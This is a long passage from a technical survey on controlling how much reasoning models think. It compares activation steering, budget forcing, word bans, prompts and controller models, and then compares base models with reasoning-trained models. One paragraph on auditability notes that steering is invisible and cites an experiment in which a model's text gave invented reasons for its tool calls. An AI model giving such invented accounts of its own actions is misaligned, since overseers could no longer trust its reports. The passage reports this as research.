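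All four studies used distilled models, which learned the wording of reasoning by imitation. Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* introduces two public SAEs for the full DeepSeek-R1 and notes that steering R1 required new insights. Researchers could use those SAEs to repeat the word-insertion test on a model trained with reinforcement learning.

SAEs trained on longer passages may depend less on individual words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from a base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They wanted the SAEs to recognize "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" as backtracking, but not "Please wait by the entrance". After they removed the cue words, one of these SAEs still detected 66% of backtracking examples, compared with under 5% for two token-level SAEs. Whether the same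 features would control backtracking in a reasoning model is still untested.

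## Activation steering compared with prompts, forced tokens and output penalties

Steering vectors for reflection often work by changing how likely the model is to write words such as "Wait", so it may be simpler to control the words directly. Software can insert or ban words, and a user can ask for shorter reasoning in the prompt, all without editing activations. If these text-level controls work as well as steering, there is little practical reason to steer, even if the vectors remain useful for studying the model.

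### Forcing the model to stop or continue

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 reasoning traces and controlled its reasoning length with two rules. When the model reaches a token limit, the software ends the reasoning and makes it answer. When the model tries to stop too soon, the software blocks the end marker and appends "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", rereads the word after "Wait" and corrects the count to three.

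Appending "Wait" helps less across a benchmark than this example suggests. On AIME 2024, appending it twice raised accuracy from 50.0% to 53.3%, or one more problem out of 30, while "Alternatively" and "Hmm" made no difference. With more repetitions, the gains levelled off and the model could fall into loops.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of the link between length and accuracy to cutting traces off at a token limit. Accuracy rises as the limit goes from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, but this shows only that stopping too early does harm. Appending "Wait" had inconsistent effects. The s1 model's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul's *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?* also reports that budget forcing helps in some cases but not in others.

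*Budget Internalization* (2026) used a Qwen3.5-4B model trained by reinforcement learning under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers deleted the model's final answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue. With a total limit of 64,000 tokens, this added about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens per problem on three benchmarks. But accuracy stopped rising at a limit of 16,000 tokens on AIME and GPQA Diamond, and at 32,000 on LiveCodeBench. Steering had a similar weakness in *ReflCtrl*, where adding reflection made traces much longer but hardly changed accuracy.

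### Asking for less reasoning

Prompts control the length of reasoning less reliably than budget forcing does. Muennighoff and colleagues found that reasoning stayed within the requested length 100% of the time with budget forcing, which guarantees this by design, and 40 to 60% of the time with prompts that set a number of tokens, a number of steps or a general level of effort.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried a token-budget prompt on QwQ-32B-Preview. The prompt shortened traces by only 3% on AIME 2024 and 12% on AMC 2023, with no loss of accuracy.

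A prompt asking for concise reasoning outperformed Eisenstadt and colleagues' progress vector at two of three token limits. Tests of a length vector should therefore include such a prompt, both alone and combined with the vector.

### Banning reflection words

Wang and colleagues' method, NoWait, bans 17 words, including "wait", "but", "maybe", "check" and "again". It gives a very low logit to every token that contains one of these words, except for accidental matches, such as "Ohio" for "oh", which the researchers removed by hand. The table shows accuracy and the change in tokens over five runs.

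| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5%, −30% | 73.3% → 71.3%, −16% | 66.7% → 68.0%, −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0%, −29% | 70.0% → 69.3%, −26% | 59.3% → 62.7%, −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7%, −13% | 81.3% → 83.3%, −16% | 66.7% → 64.4%, −14% |

On these math problems the savings were 13 to 31%, about what many steering vectors achieve, and accuracy fell by at most about two points. The 27 to 51% savings reported in the abstract also cover image and video tasks.

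The model still checks its work under the ban. On one AMC problem, the unmodified Qwen3-32B worked through essentially the same algebra five times. With the words banned, it rejected a false root and checked its solution in both equations, but did each only once.

The smaller Qwen 3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, fared worse, losing over 5 points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025. These models learned to reason by distillation, and Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend more on the wording they learned to imitate. But they are also smaller than Qwen3-32B, and a weaker model may need to check its work more. Testing the ban on a distilled model and an RL-trained model of the same size would separate the two explanations.

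### Word penalties against steering

Chen and colleagues compared SEAL with a milder version of a word ban: the logit penalty on switching words described earlier, extended to reflection words. They tried penalties of 1, 3, 10 and 20, and 3 usually worked best. These are the results on MATH-500 when they penalized both kinds of word:

| Model | Decoding | Unmodified | Penalty | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
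| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | Greedy | 67.0%, 4,526 tokens | 76.6%, 3,340 | 78.0%, 3,154 |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | Sampled | 79.9%, 4,021 tokens | 80.3%, 3,218 | 81.6%, 2,976 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | Greedy | 85.8%, 3,389 tokens | 87.4%, 2,807 | 89.4%, 2,661 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | Sampled | 89.7%, 3,334 tokens | 90.3%, 2,831 | 91.3%, 2,695 |
| QwQ-32B | Sampled | 91.1%, 3,650 tokens | 92.1%, 3,150 | 92.5%, 3,160 |

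The penalty achieved most of the gains from steering. For Qwen-1.5B with greedy decoding, it raised accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 11 for steering, and saved 86% as many tokens. With sampling, steering was more accurate than the penalty for all three models on both MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, by 0.4 to 4.0 points. The advantage was small, and the two methods were nearly tied on MATH-500 with QwQ-32B.

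Chen and colleagues explain the difference by counting rephrased reflections and transitions, such as "let me double-check". These became more common under the penalty and less common under steering. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a paragraph can begin with "Wait" (50%), an unlisted phrase that also starts a check (10%) or "So" (40%). A penalty of 3 multiplies the weight of "Wait" by e⁻³, or about 0.05, and the probabilities must then be rescaled to add up to 1:

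P(unlisted check) = 0.10 / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40) ≈ 19%

The unlisted phrase for a check becomes almost twice as likely, although the total chance of a check falls from 60% to about 24%. The penalty changes only the output probabilities, so whatever favored a check in the activations remains at the next paragraph. A steering vector can make both the listed and unlisted phrases less likely at once. Fang and colleagues' results fit this account, since raising the logits of a few keywords induced reasoning strategies less often than steering did.

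A longer list would close some of these gaps, but a model can get around any list. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, gives an example in which a ban on English doubt words led the model to check its work in Chinese. Vitenko's steering vector, at full strength, also made Qwen3-1.7B switch into Chinese in 37% of attempts on hard problems. A count of English doubt words would miss any checking done in Chinese and make both the ban and steering look more effective than they are.

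### A confident sentence against a confidence vector

Cheng and colleagues compared steering with their confidence vector to adding a confident sentence. They took points in the reasoning where the model had proposed an answer and then continued with a word such as "Wait". After each proposed answer, they either inserted a sentence stating the same answer confidently or applied the vector at the proposal's last token. They then measured whether the reasoning ended within the next 128 tokens. They also inserted a neutral sentence to control for the effect of adding any text.

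| Model | Confident sentence | Neutral sentence | Steering one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | +15.9 points | +6.2 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +27.3 points | +18.2 | +15.6 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | +44.2 points | +23.8 | +26.2 |

The confident sentence ended the reasoning most often in all three models. But the neutral sentence produced 39 to 67% of that effect. Much of the effect may therefore come from stating the answer twice in a row, which models often do just before they stop.

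Steering had the larger effect on the next word. It lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 48 to 71 percentage points, compared with 3 to 31 for the confident sentence. But steering ended fewer traces, because a model that doesn't write "Wait" immediately can still write it a sentence later. The comparison also favors the inserted sentence, because it adds many tokens that the model can draw on for the rest of the trace, while steering changed only one token. Steering every token of a neutral inserted sentence would be a fairer comparison.

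The ranking reversed when Cheng and colleagues tried to make the model reconsider its final answer. They took final proposals, where the model was about to stop, and measured how much each intervention reduced the share of traces that ended within 256 tokens. In Qwen3-32B, steering reduced it by 27.8 percentage points, replacing the proposal with a hedged one by 15.8, and appending a hedged sentence by only 4.6. Appending a hedge reduced it by only 3.7 points in the distilled model but by 19.0 in Olmo. Full-strength steering had a larger effect than either text edit in all three models.

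### A controller that inserts phrases

A fixed sentence can't suit every point in a trace. In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, a controller with 4 billion parameters, to choose the text. Their system, ACTS, pauses the reasoning model after each paragraph. The controller reads the trace and the remaining token budget, then picks one of seven strategies: understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarize or conclude. It writes the opening words of the next paragraph, such as "Wait, let me verify" for a check, and the reasoning model continues from there.

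The controller first learned from DeepSeek-R1 traces in which a language model had labelled each step's strategy and opening phrase. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to whether the final answer was right and what fraction b of the budget was left:

R = 1 + ½ · min(b, 0) if the answer is right, and R = −½ · |b| if it is wrong

A correct answer that runs 20% over budget scores 0.9, while a wrong answer that leaves 40% of the budget unused scores −0.2. The controller is therefore not rewarded for abandoning a hard problem early.

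Xia and colleagues compared ACTS with several text-level methods, including Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for only a few words per step.

| Model | Benchmark | Unmodified | Chain of Draft | ACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 92.6%, 4,339 tokens | 78.6%, 1,650 | 85.2%, 1,866 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 51.3%, 13,031 tokens | 46.0%, 11,427 | 60.0%, 8,200 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | GPQA Diamond | 38.9%, 8,422 tokens | 36.7%, 5,402 | 46.8%, 4,404 |
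| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 97.2%, 5,474 tokens | 62.6%, 3,541 | 95.2%, 3,448 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 76.0%, 14,880 tokens | 76.7%, 12,693 | 73.3%, 11,198 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA Diamond | 58.8%, 9,654 tokens | 58.3%, 5,789 | 58.6%, 6,615 |

ACTS saves a lot of tokens, but it improves accuracy only in the weaker models. Some of that improvement may come from traces that would otherwise have ended without a usable answer. The unmodified Qwen-1.5B, for example, scored 18.2% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, and ACTS raised its score to 30.1%.

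The prompt did about as well as ACTS on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-8B and used fewer tokens. Its 62.6% on MATH-500 is hard to believe, because the model solved 76.7% of much harder AIME problems with the same prompt. The terse style may have led the model to format answers in a way the grading software couldn't parse.

Xia and colleagues didn't test activation steering. On MATH-500, Azizi and colleagues' length vector saved slightly more tokens than ACTS with the same Qwen-7B model and lost no accuracy. But the two groups' scores for the unmodified model differ by almost four points, so the methods can't be ranked without testing both in the same setup.

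### How much better stopping could save

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, estimated how many reasoning tokens a model could save by stopping at the right time. They cut each trace at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each one, and found the earliest point with the highest accuracy. The overthinking ratio is the share of reasoning tokens after that point, and the accuracy loss is the drop in accuracy from that point to the end of the trace. For example, if accuracy is 20% with no reasoning, 90% after both 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and 80% at the end, after 4,000, then the overthinking ratio is 75% and the accuracy loss is 10 points.

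Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, the average ratio was 64.3% and the average loss was 9.03 points. A higher ratio didn't always come with a larger loss. MATH-500 had the highest ratio (78.8%) but a loss of only 1.8 points, while GPQA Diamond had a ratio of 61.4% and a loss of 17.0 points.

Both averages are probably too high. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance, which exaggerates the drop that follows. Guan and colleagues' check shows this effect. Using 4 answers per cut instead of 16 would have raised the ratio to 74.7% and the loss to 11.1 points, so using more than 16 would probably lower both.

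They also computed a frontier for three kinds of stopping rule, meaning the best accuracy possible at each token budget if the result of every cut were known in advance. Full reasoning scored 72.3%.

| Stopping rule | Share of tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, chosen per question | 71.4% | 73% |
| A token limit, chosen per question | 35.0% | 76% |
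| A stopping point, chosen per trace | 14.2% | 81% |

Each rule can do everything the previous one can, so the order of the three frontiers is guaranteed, and the informative result is the size of the gaps between them. Two traces for the same question differed by an average of 20 points in overthinking ratio, so a single limit per question stops some traces too early and others too late.

Guan and colleagues tested one published method of each kind: ThinkSwitcher, Predictive Scheduling and ThinkBrake. All three fell below their frontiers, as expected, because none of them has access to the right answers. The study didn't test activation steering, and its frontiers aren't an upper limit for it, because steering changes what the model writes, while a stopping rule can only cut text the model has already written.

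### What a fair comparison needs

Vitenko ran the comparison closest to a fair test, applying steering, SEAL, NoWait and an early-exit method called DEER to the same questions with the same model and token limit. To build the steering vector, Vitenko trained one model to describe Qwen3-1.7B's activations in words and another to turn those descriptions back into activations. At 35 points in a single trace where Qwen3-1.7B was about to generate text expressing self-doubt, Vitenko edited the description so that the predicted next step was an ordinary one. The vector is the average change these edits made in the rebuilt activations.

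Steering cut tokens by 45.8% on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH-500 it cut tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and on competition problems it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every model size. At half strength, its trade-off between tokens and accuracy fell between those of SEAL and DEER. A comparison needs hard problems because a test on GSM8K alone would have shown little loss of accuracy.

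Token limits must be equal too. Wang and colleagues gave NoWait 32,768 tokens but gave NoThink, a baseline that tries to skip the reasoning, only 10,000. Token counts should also include tokens spent on the control itself. DEER, for example, writes trial answers and discards most of them, so Vitenko included the trial answers in DEER's total. Sampled decoding also reduces the credit a method gets for breaking loops that greedy decoding causes.

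Giving each method equal tuning is harder. Researchers often try many layers and strengths for their own vector but use the published settings, or a single prompt, for the methods they compare it with. It is better to vary each method's main setting on problems outside the test set and compare accuracy at equal token counts. If one method scores 90% with 2,500 tokens and another scores 88% with 2,000, neither is clearly better until both have been run at several lengths.

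*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts with steering vectors made from those same prompts, because nobody can search every prompt or every steering setting. Each vector is computed from the difference in activations with and without the prompt. The vectors prevented harmful output better than the prompts did, but the test used an ordinary chat model. Repeating the comparison with a prompt for concise reasoning would show whether vectors also control reasoning length better than prompts.

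### Access, serving cost and legibility

The controls also differ in what they require and in how easily someone can see what they did.

| Control | Access needed | Extra computation | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Any chat interface | A few tokens | The instruction |
| Budget forcing | The reasoning text during generation | None to stop; more reasoning to continue | The inserted word |
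| Word ban or penalty | The model's logits | Very little | The word list |
| ACTS | The reasoning text during generation | A second model | A strategy and phrase for each step |
| Activation steering | The weights and activations | Very little once the vector exists | A layer, a strength and a list of numbers |

Users of a closed model can usually change only the prompt. Those who run an open model can also steer it, with almost no overhead. When Chen and colleagues timed responses to 50 MATH-500 problems on one GPU, steering cut the average time from 112.7 to 70.0 seconds for Qwen-1.5B and from 94.6 to 63.5 seconds for Qwen-7B. Tokens per second rose slightly because shorter traces need less memory.

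ACTS needs extra computation to run its controller. With the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it used about 74% of the computation of unmodified reasoning, a smaller reduction than in tokens. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used about 99%, because the controller is larger than the model it guides. On the same eight GPUs, ACTS produced tokens at 89 to 99% of the normal rate, compared with about half for DEER.

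Text-level controls are easier to audit than steering if the software marks what it inserts. Without these marks, a reader could take an inserted "I am confident" for the model's own assessment. Steering leaves no visible edit, and the text that follows may give a misleading account of what happened, as in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, where the text gave invented reasons for tool calls.

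## Comparisons of base models with their reasoning-trained versions

Almost all the steering vectors so far came from models that had already learned to reason, so those experiments can't show what reasoning training added. Researchers study this by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it came from. There are three main accounts of the difference. Training may create new directions for behaviors such as backtracking. It may repurpose directions the base model already has. Or the base model may already be capable of these behaviors, and training may mostly teach it when to use them.

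One way to tell these accounts apart is to take a vector from the base model's activations and add it to each model in turn. Roughly, the accounts predict the following:

| Account | Effect on the reasoning model | Effect on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| New directions | None | None |
| New use | Backtracks more | None |
| Better timing | Backtracks more | Backtracks more |

The answer may differ between behaviors, and between distilled and RL-trained models.

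### A base-model direction that makes the reasoning model backtrack

Ward and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it. The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Both models then read these traces, and the researchers recorded their layer-10 activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average over all the text to get one vector. Because both models read the same text, this comparison avoids the weakness of the earlier probes, where a reasoning model and an assistant model each read its own answers.

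The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016. But the distilled model started from the base model's weights, so its directions for many other properties probably match the base model's closely too. Comparing the two models' deduction vectors, for example, would show whether 0.74 is unusual for this pair.

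Adding the base-derived vector to the distilled model made it backtrack about as much as adding the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, as the "new use" account predicts. Ward and colleagues suggest that the vector represents something more abstract than backtracking. For example, both models might represent that a line of reasoning is going badly, while only the reasoning model has learned to respond by backtracking.

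As controls, they also steered the distilled model with the average activation, a larger copy of the current activation, and the vectors for deduction and initializing. Like the random noise, these all changed the share of "wait" and "hmm" less than the backtracking vector did.

The vector might still only make the word "Wait" more likely. The logit lens tests this by applying the model's final conversion into logits directly to a vector v from an earlier layer. The score is the average of w·v over the output vectors w of tokens containing "wait" or "but". For the toy steering vector (4, 2), an output vector of (−0.1, 0.2) gives −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so the steering vector doesn't directly promote that word. The base-derived vector at layer 10 had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at inducing backtracking. This rules out a direct boost to the words,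 but the 22 layers after layer 10 could still turn the vector into a preference for "Wait".

The keyword count is also less reliable under steering. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking. At steering strengths of 8 and 12, it classified only 48% that way, so some of the measured increase probably comes from sentences that contain the word but don't backtrack. The researchers' own reading put the share of keyword-flagged sentences that were backtracking higher, at about 83%. The base model may also reconsider in words other than "wait" and "hmm", which this count would miss.

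The experiment covers only one pair of models, and the vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Because its direction also appears in much ordinary text, Ward and colleagues present the result only as proof that a base model can contain a direction used in backtracking.

### Features found only in the reasoning model

There is also evidence of new directions in the same pair of models. The crosscoder that Troitskii and colleagues used gives each feature one direction in the base model and one in the distilled model, so it can sort features into base-only, shared and reasoning-only. Most features were shared, including many of those that affect "Wait". But the features that suppress "Wait" included a larger number of reasoning-only ones, and they conclude that training devotes a substantial number of features to controlling the word. Galichin and colleagues' search for their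 features in the base model, described earlier, also suggested that training adds new directions.

A feature that looks new may only have become stronger, since the sparsity penalty can suppress features that are weak in the base model. The result is also compatible with Ward and colleagues' vector, because the distilled model could use a direction from the base model to detect a problem and new directions to control whether it writes "Wait".

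### Reflection before reasoning training

Base models sometimes reflect without reasoning training. *From Emergence to Control* reports reflection in 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to MATH-500. In one of these answers, the model writes at step 8 that it will "reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences". Ward and colleagues' keyword count would not have included this example.

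The researchers then gave the base model traces from the distilled Qwen-1.5B, cut off just before the word "wait", and the base model reflected in 18.6% of cases. They interpret this as a sign of a hidden capacity for reflection. But a base model learns to continue text in the style it is given, and "wait" is common in the style of traces that begin "Okay, so I need to". A useful control would be to cut the traces at places where the distilled model did not reflect and measure how often the base model does.

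They also used the difference of means to build a reflection vector for the base models. Adding it to Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled the length of the answers. Appending "wait" to short answers gave an accuracy of 46.0% and used even more tokens. With the vector, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 16.1% on AIME 2024 but fell from 16.2% to 14.8% on GPQA Diamond.

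This seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues, whose vectors had no effect on a base model. However, the results for steered base models cover accuracy and length, not how often the models reflected. The vector may simply have made Qwen write fuller solutions, which would help a model that normally answers briefly. Qwen2.5 may also reflect more readily than Llama.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tracks how reflection develops during pretraining. The researchers planted small errors in worked solutions, added "Wait," at the end and had 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 continue the text. They used six datasets drawn from existing benchmarks in math, code, logic and general knowledge. In 231 of the 240 combinations of dataset and checkpoint, the model corrected at least one planted error. For example, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on 198 billion tokens,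 a small part of the full pretraining run, wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected its count.

A single success is easy to achieve when a dataset contains thousands of flawed solutions. A right answer also counted as "implicit" reflection even if the model never mentioned the error, so a model that ignored the flawed solution and solved the problem from scratch would pass. The better evidence is that the models corrected more planted errors, and pointed them out more often, as pretraining continued.

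The researchers also compared "Wait," with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". They found that accuracy after "Wait," was close to

accuracy = e · a₁ + (1 − e) · a₀

Here e is the share of responses in which the model points out an error, a₁ is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and a₀ is its accuracy with no added text when it doesn't mention an error. If e = 0.5, a₁ = 60% and a₀ = 20%, accuracy after "Wait," should be 40%. "Wait," therefore seems to help when it leads the model to acknowledge an error, after which the model is about as accurate as when the added text states that there was a mistake. That fits the account in which training mainly teaches timing, because the researchers chose when to add "Wait," and the base model sometimes then acknowledged and corrected its error.

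The models were worse at correcting their own errors, succeeding at least once in 154 of 240 combinations. This test was hard by design, since it used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong. More pretraining clearly increased how often the models said something was wrong (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88 across the datasets). Its effect on how often they then got the answer right was less consistent (0.09 to 0.69), so base models may learn to criticize an answer before they can correct it.

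### A base model steered by a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the timing account directly in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and a reasoning model determines when to steer it. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the ICML 2026 version changed both the method and the results. The description here follows the newer version unless noted.

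#### Sorting sentences with a small SAE

The hybrid needs a list of behaviors, and the researchers wanted one that didn't depend on their own labels. They averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained SAEs on 430,122 of these averages. Unlike the SAEs in the earlier experiments, these had only 5 to 50 features, with at most three active per sentence, so each feature acts as a category. OpenAI's o4-mini named the categories from example sentences, with names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declarations". Usually 10 to 20 categories were enough, judging by how well sentences fitted them and how distinct they were.

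When Venhoff and colleagues trained one of these SAEs five times, 93% of the features matched between runs, meaning their cosine similarity was above 0.7. But they also report that the features within one SAE often pointed in nearly the same direction. If so, a similarity above 0.7 between runs is easy to reach and therefore weak evidence of a match. A person who named 15 categories without seeing o4-mini's names agreed fully with o4-mini on 8 and partly on 6.

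#### Training and using the vectors

To train the vectors, the researchers had the base model read the reasoning model's traces and found every token that the base model would not have chosen. The SAE assigned each of these positions a category c. They then trained one vector v_c for each category, along with a small network that sets the strength from the base model's activation h:

h′ = h + α(h, c) · v_c

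The training made the steered base model more likely to predict the token in the trace. The base model's weights never changed.

As the base model generates text, the reasoning model processes all of it. When the two models predict different next tokens, the SAE assigns the reasoning model's activation to a category, and the vector for that category steers the base model, which then generates the token itself.

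One example problem is to find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B gets it wrong without steering. The hybrid first gets 1 using Python code, then writes that this "seems to be an underestimation", tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gets the right answer, 17. About 12% of its tokens were steered.

#### How much of the gap the hybrid recovers

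The main measure is the share of the reasoning model's advantage that the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

In the October version, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4% on MATH-500, QwQ-32B scored 86.4% and the hybrid scored 84.4%. The hybrid therefore recovered 21.0 / 23.0 = 91% of the gap. This formula is not meaningful when the reasoning model does not outscore the base model. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 83.8%, while its distilled version and the hybrid both scored 80.8%. The formula gives 100% recovery even though the hybrid scored three points below the base model, but the paper lists the recovery as 0%.

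In the newer version, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models but only about 11% for distilled ones. The 11% figure includes QwQ-32B, which the paper classes as a mixture of both types. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%.

| | October 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Four distilled models and QwQ-32B | The same five and four Open-Reasoner-Zero models |
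| Prompt for the base model | Asks for a chain of thought | Only the question and "A:" |
| Vectors | One per category and one general vector | One per category |
| Choice of strength | The reasoning model picks the likeliest of several steered tokens | A small network predicts it |
| Average recovery, distilled models | 42% | 8.5% |

The 42% is the average of the eight results that the October version lists for these four models. That average has since fallen to 8.5%, and recovery for QwQ-32B, the source of the 91% headline, must have fallen too. If adding QwQ-32B raises the average only from 8.5% to 11%, its recovery is now around 20%. Too much changed between the versions to attribute the drop to any one component, but the October result clearly depended on details of the method.

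In an experiment in the October version, the general vector, trained on passages from the reasoning model's traces regardless of category, raised the base model from 63.4% to 76.8% by itself. This closed 58% of the gap with no information about which behavior to use or when. Choosing categories at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. Using the right vectors at the right time therefore added about 7 of the 21 points gained. That estimate is uncertain because the same base model scored 59.4% on the same benchmark in another row of the results.

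In the newer version, the researchers chose a bare prompt for the base model so that any reasoning would come from the steering. But the reasoning models' prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step, and adding one to the base model's prompt might close part of the gap. The hybrid should also have to beat a base model with a good prompt.

Most of the steering also had little to do with reflection. For the RL-trained models, the three most common categories were always steps such as calculating, planning, listing given facts and declaring an answer. The results are therefore better evidence that a steered base model can do ordinary mathematical work than that it can backtrack.

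### How much the disagreement signal contributes

The October version argues that 15 vectors hold too little information to produce the right tokens for hundreds of different problems, so the ability must come from the base model. But information also comes from a full reasoning model, which processes every token and indicates where the base model is about to diverge from what the reasoning model would write.

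That signal may be very useful, because base and RL-trained models disagree at few token positions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared four pairs of these models on MATH-500. Given the same text, the RL-trained model's top token differed from the base model's at only 1.0 to 4.1% of positions. At these positions, the RL-trained model's top token was almost always among the base model's top five, with an average rank of about 2, and the base model was much less certain than elsewhere.

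Suppose the base model gives "The" a probability of 0.45 and "Let" a probability of 0.40, while the reasoning model's most likely token is "Let". Raising the logit of "Let" relative to that of "The" by just over ln(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.12 makes "Let" the base model's top token too. A vector that only makes the base model's top token less likely could therefore produce the reasoning model's token here without representing any behavior.

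*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured the differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two models' next-token probabilities and M is their average, it is

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The team calls a position highly divergent when its Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence exceeds 0.10, which is about the divergence when one model gives two tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the other gives them (0.9, 0.1). Divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B and at more than 98% for another. Inserting a small share of the RL-trained model's tokens into the base model's text recovered the gains from training, and inserting a similar share of the base model's tokens into the RL-trained model's text removed them. In the first RL-trained version, training overrode some confident predictions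 as well as changing choices between nearly equal options.

In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the next token wherever it strongly disagreed with a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. It wrote about 8% of the tokens, similar to the 5 to 12% that Venhoff and colleagues steered for their RL-trained pairs. Without steering vectors, the small model recovered most of the large one's reasoning performance and beat its own post-trained version. The larger model supplied the decisive tokens, so closing a performance gap by changing few tokens doesn't prove that the base model already had the ability.

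Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid passes on less than this, since the base model still writes every token. They also found that timing matters, since recovery was only −8% and 28% when they steered at random positions. But one would expect this result whether the gain comes from the behaviors or from the disagreement signal. To test which explanation is right, one could keep the positions and drop the vectors, for example by having the base model write its own second-choice token wherever the two models disagree. If that recovered most of the 76%, the category vectors would explain little of the gain.

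### Whether one family of RL-trained models is enough

All four RL-trained models behind the 76% figure come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which applied one training recipe to Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes. The result holds across those sizes, but the four models are closer to one repeated experiment than to four independent ones. Qwen2.5 may also be an unusually easy case, because its 14-billion-parameter base model already scored 90.8% on GSM8K in the October version, so reasoning training may have had less to add than it would in another model family.

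The contrast with distilled models may also depend less on timing than on how much each kind of training changes a model. The Qwen Pilot Team found that supervised fine-tuning changes next-token probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning does. Consistent with this, Venhoff and colleagues steered 12 to 23% of tokens in the distilled pairs and still recovered little. A distilled model has learned another model's way of writing, which a few vectors may not be able to reproduce.

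Trace length could also matter. The training traces stopped at 2,048 tokens, while traces from the distilled Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-7B average over 3,000 on MATH-500. The vectors for these models may have been trained mostly on the openings of traces, before much checking takes place.

Distilled and RL-trained models also differed in the confidence experiments, where unsteered activations tracked stopping in the RL-trained models but not in the distilled one. A good next test would compare the Olmo 3 variant trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model with the distilled-style version of the same base, since both are public.

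### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Another approach limits what reinforcement learning can change. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained only one steering vector per layer, with a reward for correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, about 0.002% of the model's size. The same vectors apply at every token, so the method needs no second model to control when they apply. The table shows accuracy on MATH after training on MATH, with recovery calculated by the same formula as for the hybrid.

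| Model | Untrained | All weights trained | Only vectors trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 92% |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the skills were already in the pretrained model, on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify what is there. This is reasonable, since a vector has too few numbers to hold much new mathematics. But the experiment shows only that amplification is enough to reach a similar score, and training all the weights may reach it in a different way.

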